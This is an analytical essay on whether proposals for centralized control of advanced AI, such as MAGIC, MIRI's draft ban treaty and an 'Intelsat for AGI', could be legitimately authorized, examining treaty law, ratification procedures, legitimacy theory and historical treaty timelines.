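# How centralized AI governance could be broadly authorized: treaties, UN votes, referendums, citizens' assemblies and polls

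## What would be centralized, and what it means to authorize it

Under centralized AI governance, one body would either develop the most advanced AI alone or decide who may develop it. No such arrangement exists. Private companies, most of them American, build the leading systems, and each government decides whether to regulate them within its own borders. Proposals for centralization come mainly from researchers who fear that competition between companies and states will produce dangerous systems before anyone knows how to control them. The proposals concern two kinds of future AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) could do essentially all economically useful tasks that people can do, and superintelligence would greatly exceed the best human experts at virtually all tasks.

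A body with this power would affect people in every country, including people whose governments had no part in setting it up. Whether anyone could rightly hand over the power depends first on what it is, and the proposals differ a good deal on that.

### Three proposals

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a secure institution that would be the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would prohibit all other training runs above a suggested limit of 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP). FLOP measure the amount of arithmetic used in training, which researchers treat as a rough proxy for how capable a model will be. Governments would require cloud-computing companies to refuse larger runs, and would withhold advanced chips from countries that did not join or broke the rules. Researchers inside the facility would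 undergo strict background checks and work in separate compartments, and anyone who leaked classified information could go to prison.

MAGIC would rest on a treaty open to all states, with benefits for every signatory. Hausenloy and colleagues imagine that the United States and a few other countries would first impose national moratoria, which could then become the basis for the treaty. They leave political feasibility aside, and their plan has no voting rule for members. *Taking control* (2023), a set of policy proposals on extinction risk, includes the same consortium and claims it would give the world "democratic oversight" of dangerous AI, but "world leaders and AI experts" would judge whether further development is safe.

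Under a second plan, nobody would build superintelligence, possibly for decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. These limits are low enough to ban training a model like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. States would also move every cluster of chips more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100 processors (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into monitored facilities, and would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train.

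An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would run this system. It would set policy by consensus, and either member could veto the decisions of the technical body beneath it. Other countries could join the treaty, but they would have no vote unless the Council later admitted them as members. Scher and colleagues defend the design by arguing that it reflects where power over AI lies, and that an agreement is easier to adapt when few parties must consent to a change. They concede that the monitoring apparatus could serve authoritarian ends, but argue that the present course is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence.

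The draft would also affect states that never sign. Parties would deny them AI chips. MIRI's *Summary* of the text says signatories could respond to credible evidence of a superintelligence project with sanctions and, in extreme cases, targeted cyber or military attacks.

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organization, proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", structured like the satellite consortium that a group of governments founded in 1964. The project would have nine founding members. Five (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes", and the other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) matter to the supply of advanced chips. The project would contract one or more AI companies to build AGI. Members would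 agree to get the project's approval before training any model above 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the limit in the other two plans.

Votes would be proportional to equity. The United States would hold 52%, the eight other founders would share 15%, and countries "in good standing", meaning those that refrain from unapproved frontier training and from aggression against members, would receive 10%. Later buyers could acquire the remaining 23% in stages. They could include China and companies, though companies would get no votes. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as which values to train into the AI or when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine).

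The founders' agreement matters more here than it may seem to. Suppose that only shares held by voting states count, and that the good-standing shares carry profits but no votes. Before any later buyer arrives, the United States would hold 52 of 67 votes, or 78%. It would keep two-thirds until later buyers held more than 11% of the equity. The draft treaty in the appendix to the same note omits the founders' agreement and requires only two-thirds of the vote share, so under this count the United States could at first decide everything alone. If unsold shares also count, it would need nearly all of the other founders' 15%. A state asked to approve the treaty would want to know which voting rule it was approving.

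Forethought also proposes physical checks against American defection. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for the data centers. If engineers can make it work, each founding member would also hold part of the encrypted model.

### Authorization and its neighbors

Authorization is an act by which those entitled to decide give a body the right to exercise a stated power. A legislature does this when it approves a treaty with a 10^24 FLOP limit. One can tell when the act took place, who performed it, and what it covers.

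Legitimacy is a body's right to rule, judged by reasons and standards rather than by what people think of the body. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) divides this right into two claims. The first is that the institution's officials are morally justified in making rules and penalizing disobedience. The second is that the people subject to the rules have reasons to comply, or at least not to interfere, whether or not they approve of each rule. Authorization can give a body this right but does not guarantee it. For example, a dictator may lawfully join a treaty, but this may do little to show that the new body has a right to rule the dictator's subjects.

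Buchanan and Keohane also distinguish the right to rule from perceived legitimacy, the widespread belief that an institution has that right. Surveys can measure this belief, and it matters in practice because multilateral institutions are unlikely to thrive if democratic publics reject them. But people can be wrong about who has a right to rule them, and skilled publicity could convince them that an institution has that right when it doesn't.

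Public support is approval of a goal or a policy. Scher and colleagues describe how, in late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was scientific consensus on its safety and "strong public buy-in". The signatories supported that goal but did not give any body the power to pursue it. Consultation lets people give their views while someone else makes the decision. Under MIRI's draft, for example, the Executive Council could invite selected countries to its deliberations, show them sensitive information and let them argue their positions before the United States and China decided.

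Part-ownership is harder to distinguish from authorization, because shareholders vote. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Bostrom (2025) proposes leaving AGI to one or more companies whose shares would be open to buyers everywhere. In the fullest version, a single American "AGI Corp" would sell stock to foreign citizens and governments, including rivals, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. Shares might carry one, ten or a thousand votes, depending on their class. The US government would pledge not to nationalize the company but would keep its power to regulate it and even to halt its development work.

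Bostrom defends open investment by comparing it with a nationalized American project. Americans make up about 4.2% of the world's population, so a nationalized project would exclude the other 95.8%. He measures the difference with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone holds the same) to 1 (one person holds everything). World stock ownership has a Gini coefficient of perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, while a project controlled equally by all Americans and by nobody else would have one of about 0.96. Bostrom grants that people in poor countries would have very little influence per person under open investment, but he thinks they would probably have even less under the realistic alternatives. He also thinks governments and charities could buy shares on their behalf.

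This is plausible as a claim about who gains, although the Gini figures describe holdings, and a class of thousand-vote shares could concentrate control while ownership stayed wide. It fails as a route to authorization because buying a share only gives a person a vote inside the company. Shareholders have no standing to give the company rights over the billions of people who bought nothing. The company's permission to build AGI would still come from American law. Intelsat for AGI also ties votes to money, but under that proposal member governments would sign a treaty, which would supply whatever authority the project had.

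### Standards for judging legitimacy

An act of authorization may fail to confer a right to rule, so judging it requires a standard. In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, Scharpf (1998) says a legitimating argument must establish a moral duty to obey collective decisions even when they conflict with one's own preferences. He identifies two democratic arguments of this kind. The first, input legitimacy, is that decisions express the preferences of the people they bind. The second, output legitimacy, is that decisions serve those people's common interest. In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, Schmidt (2010) added throughput legitimacy, which depends on how efficiently, openly and accountably officials make decisions.

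The case for centralized AI governance rests mostly on results, namely avoiding catastrophe, and Scharpf's framework gives results real weight. The framework also helps explain why a purely national decision about AI seems inadequate. When one country's choices affect another, some of the people affected have no say. Scharpf's example is the German central bank, whose interest rates could cause unemployment in France. One remedy is to widen the group that decides. If that group decides by majority, as in a worldwide vote on AI, the outvoted must trust the majority to consider their welfare, and Scharpf doubts that such trust exists without a shared identity. Unanimous consent, which a treaty open to every state would need, doesn't require that trust, but seeking it when interests conflict may prevent any effective decision.

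Schmidt (2019), in *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?*, also argues that good results can partly make up for low participation, and high participation for poor results. Good procedure can't make up for either, but corrupt or biased procedure damages the legitimacy that participation and results provide. An AI agency with careful audits and published minutes would therefore still need consent or results. Its results would be unusually hard to see, because if no catastrophe occurs, the agency may have prevented one or there may have been none to prevent.

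The standard that best fits the present problem comes from Buchanan and Keohane, who wrote about institutions such as the World Trade Organization and the UN Security Council. They first reject three simpler tests.

The consent of states cannot be enough, because many governments violate their own citizens' rights and have no legitimacy to pass on. Universal consent should not be required either, because that would give tyrannies a veto. The consent of democratic states is a better test, but a weak democracy may join because staying out would harm it too much, voters are many steps removed from international officials, and many of the people affected live outside those states. Global democracy, in which everyone has an equal say, lacks its preconditions, because there is no worldwide political community that habitually debates common questions and no structure through which it could exercise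 control.

Buchanan and Keohane instead propose what they call the Complex Standard. A global institution should have the ongoing consent of democratic states that respect rights. It should not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, it should deliver benefits that no feasible alternative would deliver significantly better, and it should follow its own stated goals and procedures. It should also give outsiders enough information to check all this and to contest its aims. These are matters of degree, and an institution that falls short on one may still be legitimate if the alternative is bad enough. Advocates of a halt to AI development could appeal to that allowance.

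The standard would nonetheless be hard for the AI proposals to meet, for two reasons. First, Buchanan and Keohane had in mind institutions that generally wield no coercive power, whereas MIRI's draft provides for military strikes. A standard made for weaker institutions is plausibly a minimum for more powerful ones. Second, Buchanan and Keohane hold that an institution creates a presumption against its own legitimacy if it persistently withholds the information outsiders need. MAGIC would be among the most secret facilities on Earth, and under MIRI's draft the details of tests on new models would stay secret by default. There are good security reasons for this secrecy, since published methods could help others build the systems in question, but outsiders would have to take much of the body's conduct on trust.

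### Six questions for every mechanism

Advocates could present the result of any treaty, UN vote, referendum, citizens' assembly or poll as the world's approval. The same six questions help establish what each has actually produced.

- Who speaks? Ministers, legislators, voters and survey respondents can all say yes, but only some of them are entitled to transfer power.
- For how many people do they speak, and who is missing? A large number of participants may still come from a small part of the world.
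- On what exact proposal? "International control of AI" could describe both MAGIC and MIRI's draft, though the first would build systems that the second would forbid.
- How well informed are they? Few people have a settled view on whether the limit should be 10^24 or 10^27 FLOP, and the difference decides which companies may continue to operate as they do.
- With what binding force? An answer may create legal duties, put political pressure on those who can create them, or do neither.
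- How soon can the answer come? Approval that arrives after the power is in use can ratify or condemn it, but cannot have permitted it.

### Nine founders and the rest of the world

Intelsat for AGI offers a worked example of the second question. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* gives the following estimates for 2025.

| Founding member | Population (millions) |
|---|---|
| United States | 347 |
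| Japan | 123 |
| Germany | 84 |
| United Kingdom | 70 |
| South Korea | 52 |
| Canada | 40 |
| Australia | 27 |
| Netherlands | 18 |
| New Zealand | 5 |
| All nine | 766 |
| World | 8,232 |

The nine states contain 9.3% of humanity, so even if all their governments and citizens agreed, more than nine in ten people would have had no part in the decision. Influence within the nine would also be uneven. The 347 million Americans would have 52% of the equity and the 419 million people in the other eight countries would have 15%, which is about four times as much per person for Americans.

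The two members of MIRI's Council, the United States and China, together have about 21% of the world's population, more than twice the share of the nine founders. But China holds no competitive national elections, so on Buchanan and Keohane's view that 21% would represent less consent than it appears to.

In the Forethought note, MacAskill calls the founding group "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" and considers a UN-led project more legitimate. He defends the smaller group as possibly the only feasible way to get meaningful international control, when the alternative is a single country making all the decisions.

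Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a companion piece from MacAskill's series with Rose Hadshar, makes the fuller argument. If AI improves so quickly after AGI that the first project to build it becomes a de facto world government, the note argues, a coalition of democracies would be preferable to a global democracy for three reasons. First, the United States would have to give up a great deal of power in a global democracy and would probably refuse, so pushing hard for one might lead to a purely American project. Second, a global democracy would represent only a modestly wider range of moral views. Going from one ruler to a hundred million people multiplies the number represented by a hundred million, but going from hundreds of millions to eight billion multiplies it by only about ten. Third, a global electorate might be friendlier to authoritarian rule. In a survey of 24 countries,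 64% of respondents said that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project.

The same note rejects one vote per country because around a hundred small states would each have at least a hundred times as much voting power per person as the United States. It also rejects one vote per person because a country could seize control by increasing its population, which might become easy if digital minds counted as citizens. It favors fixed, weighted votes instead, but presents these conclusions as weakly held and notes that other factors might outweigh them.

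The feasibility argument is the strongest of the three, and nothing in the theory of legitimacy refutes it, since an unattainable arrangement authorizes nobody. The argument about numbers is weaker because it is about how many moral outlooks would be represented, to which the last several billion people add little. Authorization depends on whether the people under a power, or those entitled to act for them, have agreed to it, so each excluded person counts as much as each included one. The survey figures measure attitudes to national government, not how the same people would vote on the control of AI, where many might fear a foreign strongman more than they admire a domestic one.

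Buchanan and Keohane raised the more basic objection two decades before these proposals. Democratic governments answer to their own citizens and tend to be richer and more powerful than other governments. If only their consent matters, the resulting body may be accountable to the well-off and indifferent to the world's poorest people. Forethought recommends giving outsiders a share of the profits and promising to respect their sovereignty, which would reduce the harm. But the coalition would decide what outsiders receive, and outsiders would have no vote they could use to make it keep its promises.

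The case for a coalition of democracies is not a reason to choose these nine countries in particular. Forethought chose them for their intelligence ties and their place in the chip industry. Adding India, an electoral democracy of about 1.46 billion people, would raise the founders' share of the world's population from 9% to 27%. The coalition is therefore narrow partly because of choices about bargaining and security, and a different design could include more of the world's population without global democracy.

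### The time available

Any mechanism has to work before the power it concerns is in use, and some forecasters think that leaves little more than a year from early December 2026. In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the forecasters thought it more likely than not that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Digg reported in November 2026 that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, provisionally 65%. Legg uses the term for a system that can do the cognitive tasks one would ordinarily expect of a person, a lower bar than AGI as defined above.

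*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) agrees that capabilities will keep improving quickly, but argues that AI will transform society more slowly, at the pace of human and organizational change. It takes the automation of AI research seriously but doesn't assume that this leads to superintelligence. If this view is right, a procedure that takes several years could still shape most of what matters.

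How much extra time this view allows depends on what a body is for. Rules on the use of AI in hospitals or courts can develop as hospitals and courts adopt it. A body that controls training has to exist before the training happens. Scher and colleagues stress this because once a dangerous model exists, governments must police its use as well as its creation. The deadline for MAGIC, Intelsat for AGI and MIRI's draft is therefore the arrival of the capability. Slow adoption would give them more time only if AI that outperforms the best experts were fairly harmless until society had reorganized itself around it, which supporters of all three plans deny.

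## Treaty ratification by states

States usually create international bodies by treaty, a written agreement between states that creates obligations under international law. MAGIC, Intelsat for AGI and MIRI's ban would each depend on one. Most of the rules for making treaties are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which took more than ten years to enter into force. The United States signed it in 1970 and has never ratified it, though American officials accept much of it as customary law.

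### From a draft to an obligation

Governments first negotiate a text. Their representatives normally carry a document, called "full powers", showing that they may act for the state, though presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers do not need one. Adopting the text then fixes its wording. Every state that helped draft it must agree, except at an international conference, where two-thirds of the states present and voting can adopt it unless the same majority chooses another rule. Adoption does not oblige any state to carry out the treaty.

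Signing a treaty usually means only that a government intends to seek approval at home, but until it makes clear that it will not join, it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. A government that signed a ban on large training runs and then began one would probably breach this duty if the run could produce the kind of system the signatories wanted to prevent.

Ratification is the step at which a state accepts a treaty's obligations. The parliamentary vote that people often call ratification only permits the government to ratify. The government then ratifies by depositing a formal document with an agreed custodian, often the UN Secretary-General, and it may decide not to do so even after winning the vote. A state that did not sign in time can usually join later by accession, which has the same effect. States may also agree that signature alone is enough,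 which removes the wait for ratification and, in many countries, the parliamentary vote.

A treaty enters into force when it meets the condition its negotiators chose, such as sixty ratifications. If they chose none, every state that negotiated the treaty must consent to be bound by it. Once it is in force, each party must carry it out in good faith and cannot use its domestic law as an excuse for not doing so. Governments sometimes agree to apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force.

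### States outside the treaty

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a state that has not consented to it. Such a state becomes bound only if it accepts the obligation in writing or if the rule becomes customary international law, which develops from the general practice of states, often over decades. The UN Security Council can impose obligations on all 193 member states, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto them.

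A treaty that bans advanced AI or creates a monopoly on it could fail because of one capable outsider, whereas an agreement to protect migratory birds does some good even if forty countries ignore it. Suppose that 150 states gave MAGIC the sole right to train advanced AI. The monopoly would cover only their territory, so a company in another country could train the same kind of system without anyone breaking the treaty. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They thought an agreement between the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably hold for a couple of years before the next developer caught up.

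Parties can still control their own dealings with outsiders. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals with states that did not join. This imposed no duty on outsiders but made staying out expensive, and nearly every state eventually joined. Refusing to sell AI chips to non-members would work similarly. But Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, is not a UN member and cannot join most multilateral treaties, so the parties would need a separate arrangement with it in a form that China could accept.

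Force against states outside the treaty is much harder to justify. MIRI's treaty proposal calls the cyber and military attacks it would permit "Protective Actions" and cites the right of self-defense in Article 51 of the UN Charter. Each party would also promise not to treat another party's measured strike as an act of aggression, and not to retaliate. But a state outside the treaty would have made no such promise, and the parties cannot give one another a right to bomb it. Their legal case would have to rest on the Charter, which allows self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments read this to include an imminent attack. Extending it to a training run that might produce a dangerous system would be a much larger step.

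### Does ratification authorize the body?

The case for treating ratification as authorization has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Governments are entitled to speak for their peoples in foreign affairs.
2. A government that ratifies a treaty gives its people's free and informed consent.
3. Consent from enough states gives an international body the right to use the powers in its treaty.
4. Ratification by enough states would therefore authorize a body that controls advanced AI.

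Unelected governments are the obvious problem for the claim that states speak for their peoples when they ratify treaties. Treaty law deliberately allows every state to make treaties, whoever runs it, because otherwise each coup would put a country's existing commitments in doubt. Even when a democratic leader bypasses the legislature, the leader's consent stands unless it manifestly violated a domestic rule of fundamental importance.

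To be effective, a ban needs China's promise more than it needs the authorization of China's people. Ratification gives the other parties a commitment to which they can hold a government, and it does this equally well for elected and unelected governments. But a binding promise from Beijing would do little to show that 1.4 billion people had agreed to the ban. A defender of treating ratification as popular consent might argue that those people have no other representative, so ignoring their government's consent would silence them entirely. That is a good reason to let unelected governments join, but not to count their citizens as having consented.

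Pressure raises doubts about whether consent is free. A treaty is void if a state concluded it because of an unlawful threat or use of force, but this rule does not cover economic pressure. A group of developing countries wanted to include economic pressure at the conference that drafted the Vienna Convention, but the conference instead adopted a separate declaration condemning military, political and economic coercion. Scher and colleagues expect US and Chinese influence to bring in nearly all other states, including reluctant ones, with economic sanctions where milder incentives fail. A small country that joined under economic pressure would give legally valid consent, though it might have had little choice.

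One reply is that staying out of almost any useful treaty has disadvantages, yet nobody concludes that countries joined the Montreal Protocol involuntarily. Another is that if building superintelligence would endanger everyone, no state has a right to build it, so pressing a state not to is less objectionable than extorting a concession. I think the second reply is sound if the danger is as great as MIRI believes, but it bases the body's authority on the need to prevent harm rather than on consent. MIRI's draft would also prohibit superintelligence projects everywhere, so a state would face much the same prohibition whether or not it signed.

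Leaving would be difficult as well. A party to MIRI's agreement would have to give twelve months' notice to withdraw, compared with ninety days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that time it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, and after leaving it would still be subject to Protective Actions. The drafters have a reason to make withdrawal hard, since North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and went on to build nuclear weapons. However, Buchanan and Keohane's standard requires the ongoing consent of democratic states, and continued membership is weak evidence of consent when a country would lose its AI industry by leaving.

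The consent must also be informed, but few legislators can judge where to set a limit on AI training, and even specialists disagree. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals whose lowest thresholds for regulation ranged from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a factor of ten thousand. The usual reply is that parliaments approve nuclear and chemical treaties without mastering physics or chemistry. They take advice on the science and concentrate on who will hold power, how those people might abuse it and how to remove them. A legislature could do the same for AI.

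This reply works only if the terms on power stay fixed after the vote. By default, an amendment to a multilateral treaty does not bind a party that rejects it. Under MIRI's draft, amendments would instead take effect once the Executive Council agrees to them by consensus. Other parties could recommend changes, but the Council would not have to adopt them. Brazil's legislators, for example, would be approving the initial limits and also giving Washington and Beijing the power to rewrite the agreement. The Montreal Protocol keeps its rules current in a less lopsided way, because all parties have a vote. If consensus fails, a two-thirds vote can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, and the change binds every party without a new ratification.

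Treaty law sets a low standard for informed consent. A state can escape a treaty because of a factual error only if the mistaken fact was an essential basis of its consent and nothing had put it on notice of a possible mistake. Forecasts about AI are so openly uncertain that every government is on notice. Fraud is a better ground, because if a government obtained other states' signatures by hiding what its companies' systems could do, those states could ask to have their consent set aside.

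The remaining premise concerns how many states are enough. Negotiators choose a threshold to make a treaty workable, and meeting it puts the treaty into force only among the states that have joined. Those states can also represent a very small share of the world's population. Sixty ratifications were enough to bring the recent treaty on the high seas into force, and the sixty least populous UN member states have about 60 million inhabitants in total by UN estimates, or less than 1% of humanity. Even if every government were democratic and well informed, the argument would establish authority only over the ratifying countries, while a body with a global monopoly would also exercise power over the rest of the world.

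### Approval at home

Ratification carries more authority when an elected legislature could have refused it. Countries differ greatly on this.

In the United States, the president may ratify a treaty only after two-thirds of the senators present approve it. If all 100 vote, 34 can block it, and the 34 senators from the least populous states represent about 7% of Americans. The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48. It approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997 by 74 to 26, with 28 conditions, five days before the convention entered into force.

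Most binding American agreements are now made without submitting a treaty to the Senate. In a congressional-executive agreement, simple majorities of both houses authorize or approve the deal, as they do for most trade agreements. In a sole executive agreement, the president relies on existing presidential powers. The choice of procedure doesn't change other countries' obligations under international law, but it matters in American law. A president acting alone cannot normally create new crimes or license private companies, so a limit on training runs would need legislation. The Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that even a treaty approved by the Senate may need a further act of Congress before American courts can enforce it. A 1961 statute also forbids the executive from limiting American armaments "in a militarily significant manner" except by treaty or with Congress's authorization,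 though lawyers would argue about whether an AI model is an armament.

I doubt that a two-thirds vote in the Senate always gives an agreement more authority than majorities in both houses. The two-thirds vote shows broader support among senators, but the House of Representatives represents the population more proportionally, and its members face voters every two years. An agreement that passed both houses would have a respectable mandate, whereas a sole executive agreement would have only the president's.

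Britain requires less of its Parliament. Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, ministers must normally lay a treaty before both houses for 21 sitting days before ratifying it. The House of Commons can delay ratification indefinitely by repeatedly voting against it. If only the House of Lords objects, ministers can still ratify the treaty after explaining why. The act does not guarantee a debate or a vote, and the government largely controls the Commons timetable. Parliament often has more leverage through domestic law, because a treaty does not change British law until Parliament legislates. The act also covers only agreements that are binding under international law, so a minister could sign a non-binding memorandum on a joint AI project without laying it before Parliament.

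### How long states have taken

The table below shows the time from opening for signature to entry into force. Party counts are as of early 2026, except the AI convention's, which is as of October 2026.

| Treaty | Opened for signature | Entered into force | Time | Condition | Parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | July 1, 1968 | March 5, 1970 | 20 months | 3 named nuclear powers and 40 other states | About 190 |
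| Montreal Protocol | September 16, 1987 | January 1, 1989 | 15 months | 11 ratifications covering two-thirds of consumption | 198 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | January 13, 1993 | April 29, 1997 | 51 months | 65 ratifications | 193 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | September 24, 1996 | Not in force | Over 30 years so far | 44 named states | 178 ratifications |
| Paris Agreement | April 22, 2016 | November 4, 2016 | 6 months | 55 parties covering 55% of emissions | 194 |
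| High seas treaty | September 20, 2023 | January 17, 2026 | 28 months | 60 ratifications | Over 80 |
| Council of Europe AI convention | September 5, 2024 | Not in force | 27 months so far | 5 ratifications, 3 from Council of Europe members | 1 ratification |

These figures leave out the negotiations, which often take longer. The high seas treaty, also called the BBNJ Agreement, protects marine life outside national waters. The United Nations dates its adoption to June 2023, and IISD's *With 60 Ratifications BBNJ Agreement to Enter into Force in January 2026* reports that nearly two decades of talks came first. Its 28 months were still quick. IDDRI, a French institute for sustainable development policy, puts the average for recent environmental agreements at four years, and about twice that for agreements on the oceans. Chronicle India counted more than 80 ratifications of the treaty by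 January 2026, including China's, while the United States had signed but not ratified.

The Paris Agreement took effect quickly largely because it imposed few new legal obligations. Each government set its own emissions target, and missing the target carried no penalty. President Obama could therefore join without Senate approval. The United States and China, which together produced about 38% of the emissions counted toward the threshold, joined on the same day in September 2016. The agreement entered into force four days before that year's American presidential election. The winner, Donald Trump, took the United States out in 2020, Joe Biden brought it back in 2021, and Trump took it out again in January 2026.

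The Montreal Protocol had firmer obligations and more support from industry. A few companies made most of the chemicals, and DuPont, the largest producer, came to support international limits in 1986 while it worked on substitutes. Scientists had reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. The first version of the protocol required industrialized countries to halve their use of the main chemicals by the end of the 1990s and gave developing countries ten extra years. Governments made the limits much stricter once the treaty was working.

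Great powers can move faster still when only a few need to agree. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, on August 5, 1963. The US Senate approved it in September by 80 to 19, and it was in force by October 10. Test ban talks had gone on for years, held up by a dispute over inspections that this treaty avoided by allowing underground tests.

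The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty cannot take effect until it is ratified by all 44 states that its negotiators listed as having nuclear reactors and taking part in the talks. The rule was meant to prevent a ban that omitted an important nuclear state, but it gave each of the 44 a veto. Nine ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. The Non-Proliferation Treaty avoided this problem by requiring ratification by only three of the five nuclear powers, and the other two, France and China, did not join until 1992.

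Some of the conditions behind the fast treaties hold for AI, since a few companies build the leading models and a few make the chips. But DuPont could sell substitutes for the chemicals it gave up, whereas MAGIC or a ban would end the AI companies' main line of research. The ozone treaty also began with moderate cuts, while a ban would be strictest where governments most want to compete. Scientists had measured damage to the ozone layer, but the danger from superintelligence is still a forecast. Most importantly, Washington and Beijing have no common position like the one that sped up ratification of the Paris Agreement.

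Even if governments suddenly changed their minds, they would have little time. If a finished AI treaty had opened for signature on December 5, 2026, it would enter into force in June 2027 at the pace of the Paris Agreement, or in March 2028 at the pace of the Montreal Protocol. No government has such a text ready. The earlier date is less realistic for a treaty with strict limits and inspections.

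The Council of Europe's AI convention shows how slow even an undemanding agreement can be. The Council is a human rights organization with 46 member states, separate from the European Union. Its convention requires parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not create a body to control AI training, and it exempts national defense. Governments may also choose how to deal with private companies. Norway declared that it would apply the convention's principles to them, while Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures".

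The Council of Europe's convention on artificial intelligence had 21 signatories in June 2026, by the Council's count, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan but not China or India. European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the European Parliament approved the convention by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. The EU then ratified it on May 15, 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). In October, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* still listed no other ratifications. The convention can't enter into force without at least four more, including three from member states of the Council, and the EU isn't a member. If all four came in December 2026, it would enter into force on April 1, 2027.

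### How an AI treaty might enter into force

MIRI's draft could not operate without the United States and China, which would make up its Executive Council. If those two governments negotiated the agreement alone and set no other condition, their ratifications would bring it into force under the Vienna Convention's default rule. Other states could then join. The agreement might take effect quickly, perhaps as fast as the Partial Test Ban Treaty did, but two states would have settled its terms before any others consented. If thirty states negotiated it and kept the default rule, any one of them could prevent it from taking effect.

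Scholefield and colleagues propose a "conditional AI safety treaty", under which developers would need rigorous oversight to train models above a computing threshold. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. "Conditional" therefore refers to when development must stop, and governments would still have to decide what brings the treaty into force. If they did not, the same default would apply, and every state that drafted the treaty would have to ratify it, even if the group was large.

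The Montreal Protocol, which required ratification by both a minimum number of states and a minimum share of the regulated activity, is probably a better model for either proposal. To use illustrative numbers, an AI treaty might take effect once twenty states with 80% of the world's advanced computing power had ratified it. Since the United States has far more than a fifth of that power, the treaty could not take effect without it. China's share is smaller, so negotiators would have to make its ratification a separate condition if they wanted to guarantee its participation. Both countries would then have a veto, which is unattractive in principle but hard to avoid for a ban that either could defeat.

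Governments could also begin with a framework convention, a treaty that states general duties and leaves the details to later agreements called protocols. Scholefield and colleagues say its main attraction is flexibility, because governments can agree on some obligations before they have the knowledge or political will for others. It would also help with informed consent if each important protocol needed its own ratification, though this would take more time. Some of the researchers they review think any treaty is infeasible in the short to medium term and prefer voluntary standards and codes of conduct.

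### Agreements that skip ratification

Political agreements can be ready much sooner than treaties because they create no legal obligations. The United States signed one, the New Delhi Declaration on AI, in February 2026 alongside more than 80 other countries, according to MeriTalk's *US Backs New Delhi AI Pact Emphasizing Innovation, Voluntary Safeguards* (2026). The declaration has about four times as many signatories as the Council of Europe's convention has collected in two years.

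The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026, is a one-page agreement with companies, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. President Trump described it as "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that it calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. The accord mentions future "laws or regulations" only vaguely and, as Kanchwala (2026) notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, creates no legally binding rules. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that the companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, with minimum standards for internal controls due a month later.

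If the companies meet those dates, the accord will have changed their practices sooner than almost any treaty could. But each company made commitments only for itself, and none gave an outside body power over its competitors. Congress did not vote on the accord, and no other countries took part. The accord does not authorize anything like centralized AI governance, although Trump compared it to a constitution.

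In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a forum of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" among governments on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The compact could in principle be a treaty, since that depends on what states intend and not on the title they choose, but the G20 works through non-binding declarations. In 2026 its members, including China and Russia, also endorsed American-backed principles that favor light regulation and discourage new regulatory agencies. An agreement among them on human control of AI is conceivable, but a transfer of power to a new international body is much less so.

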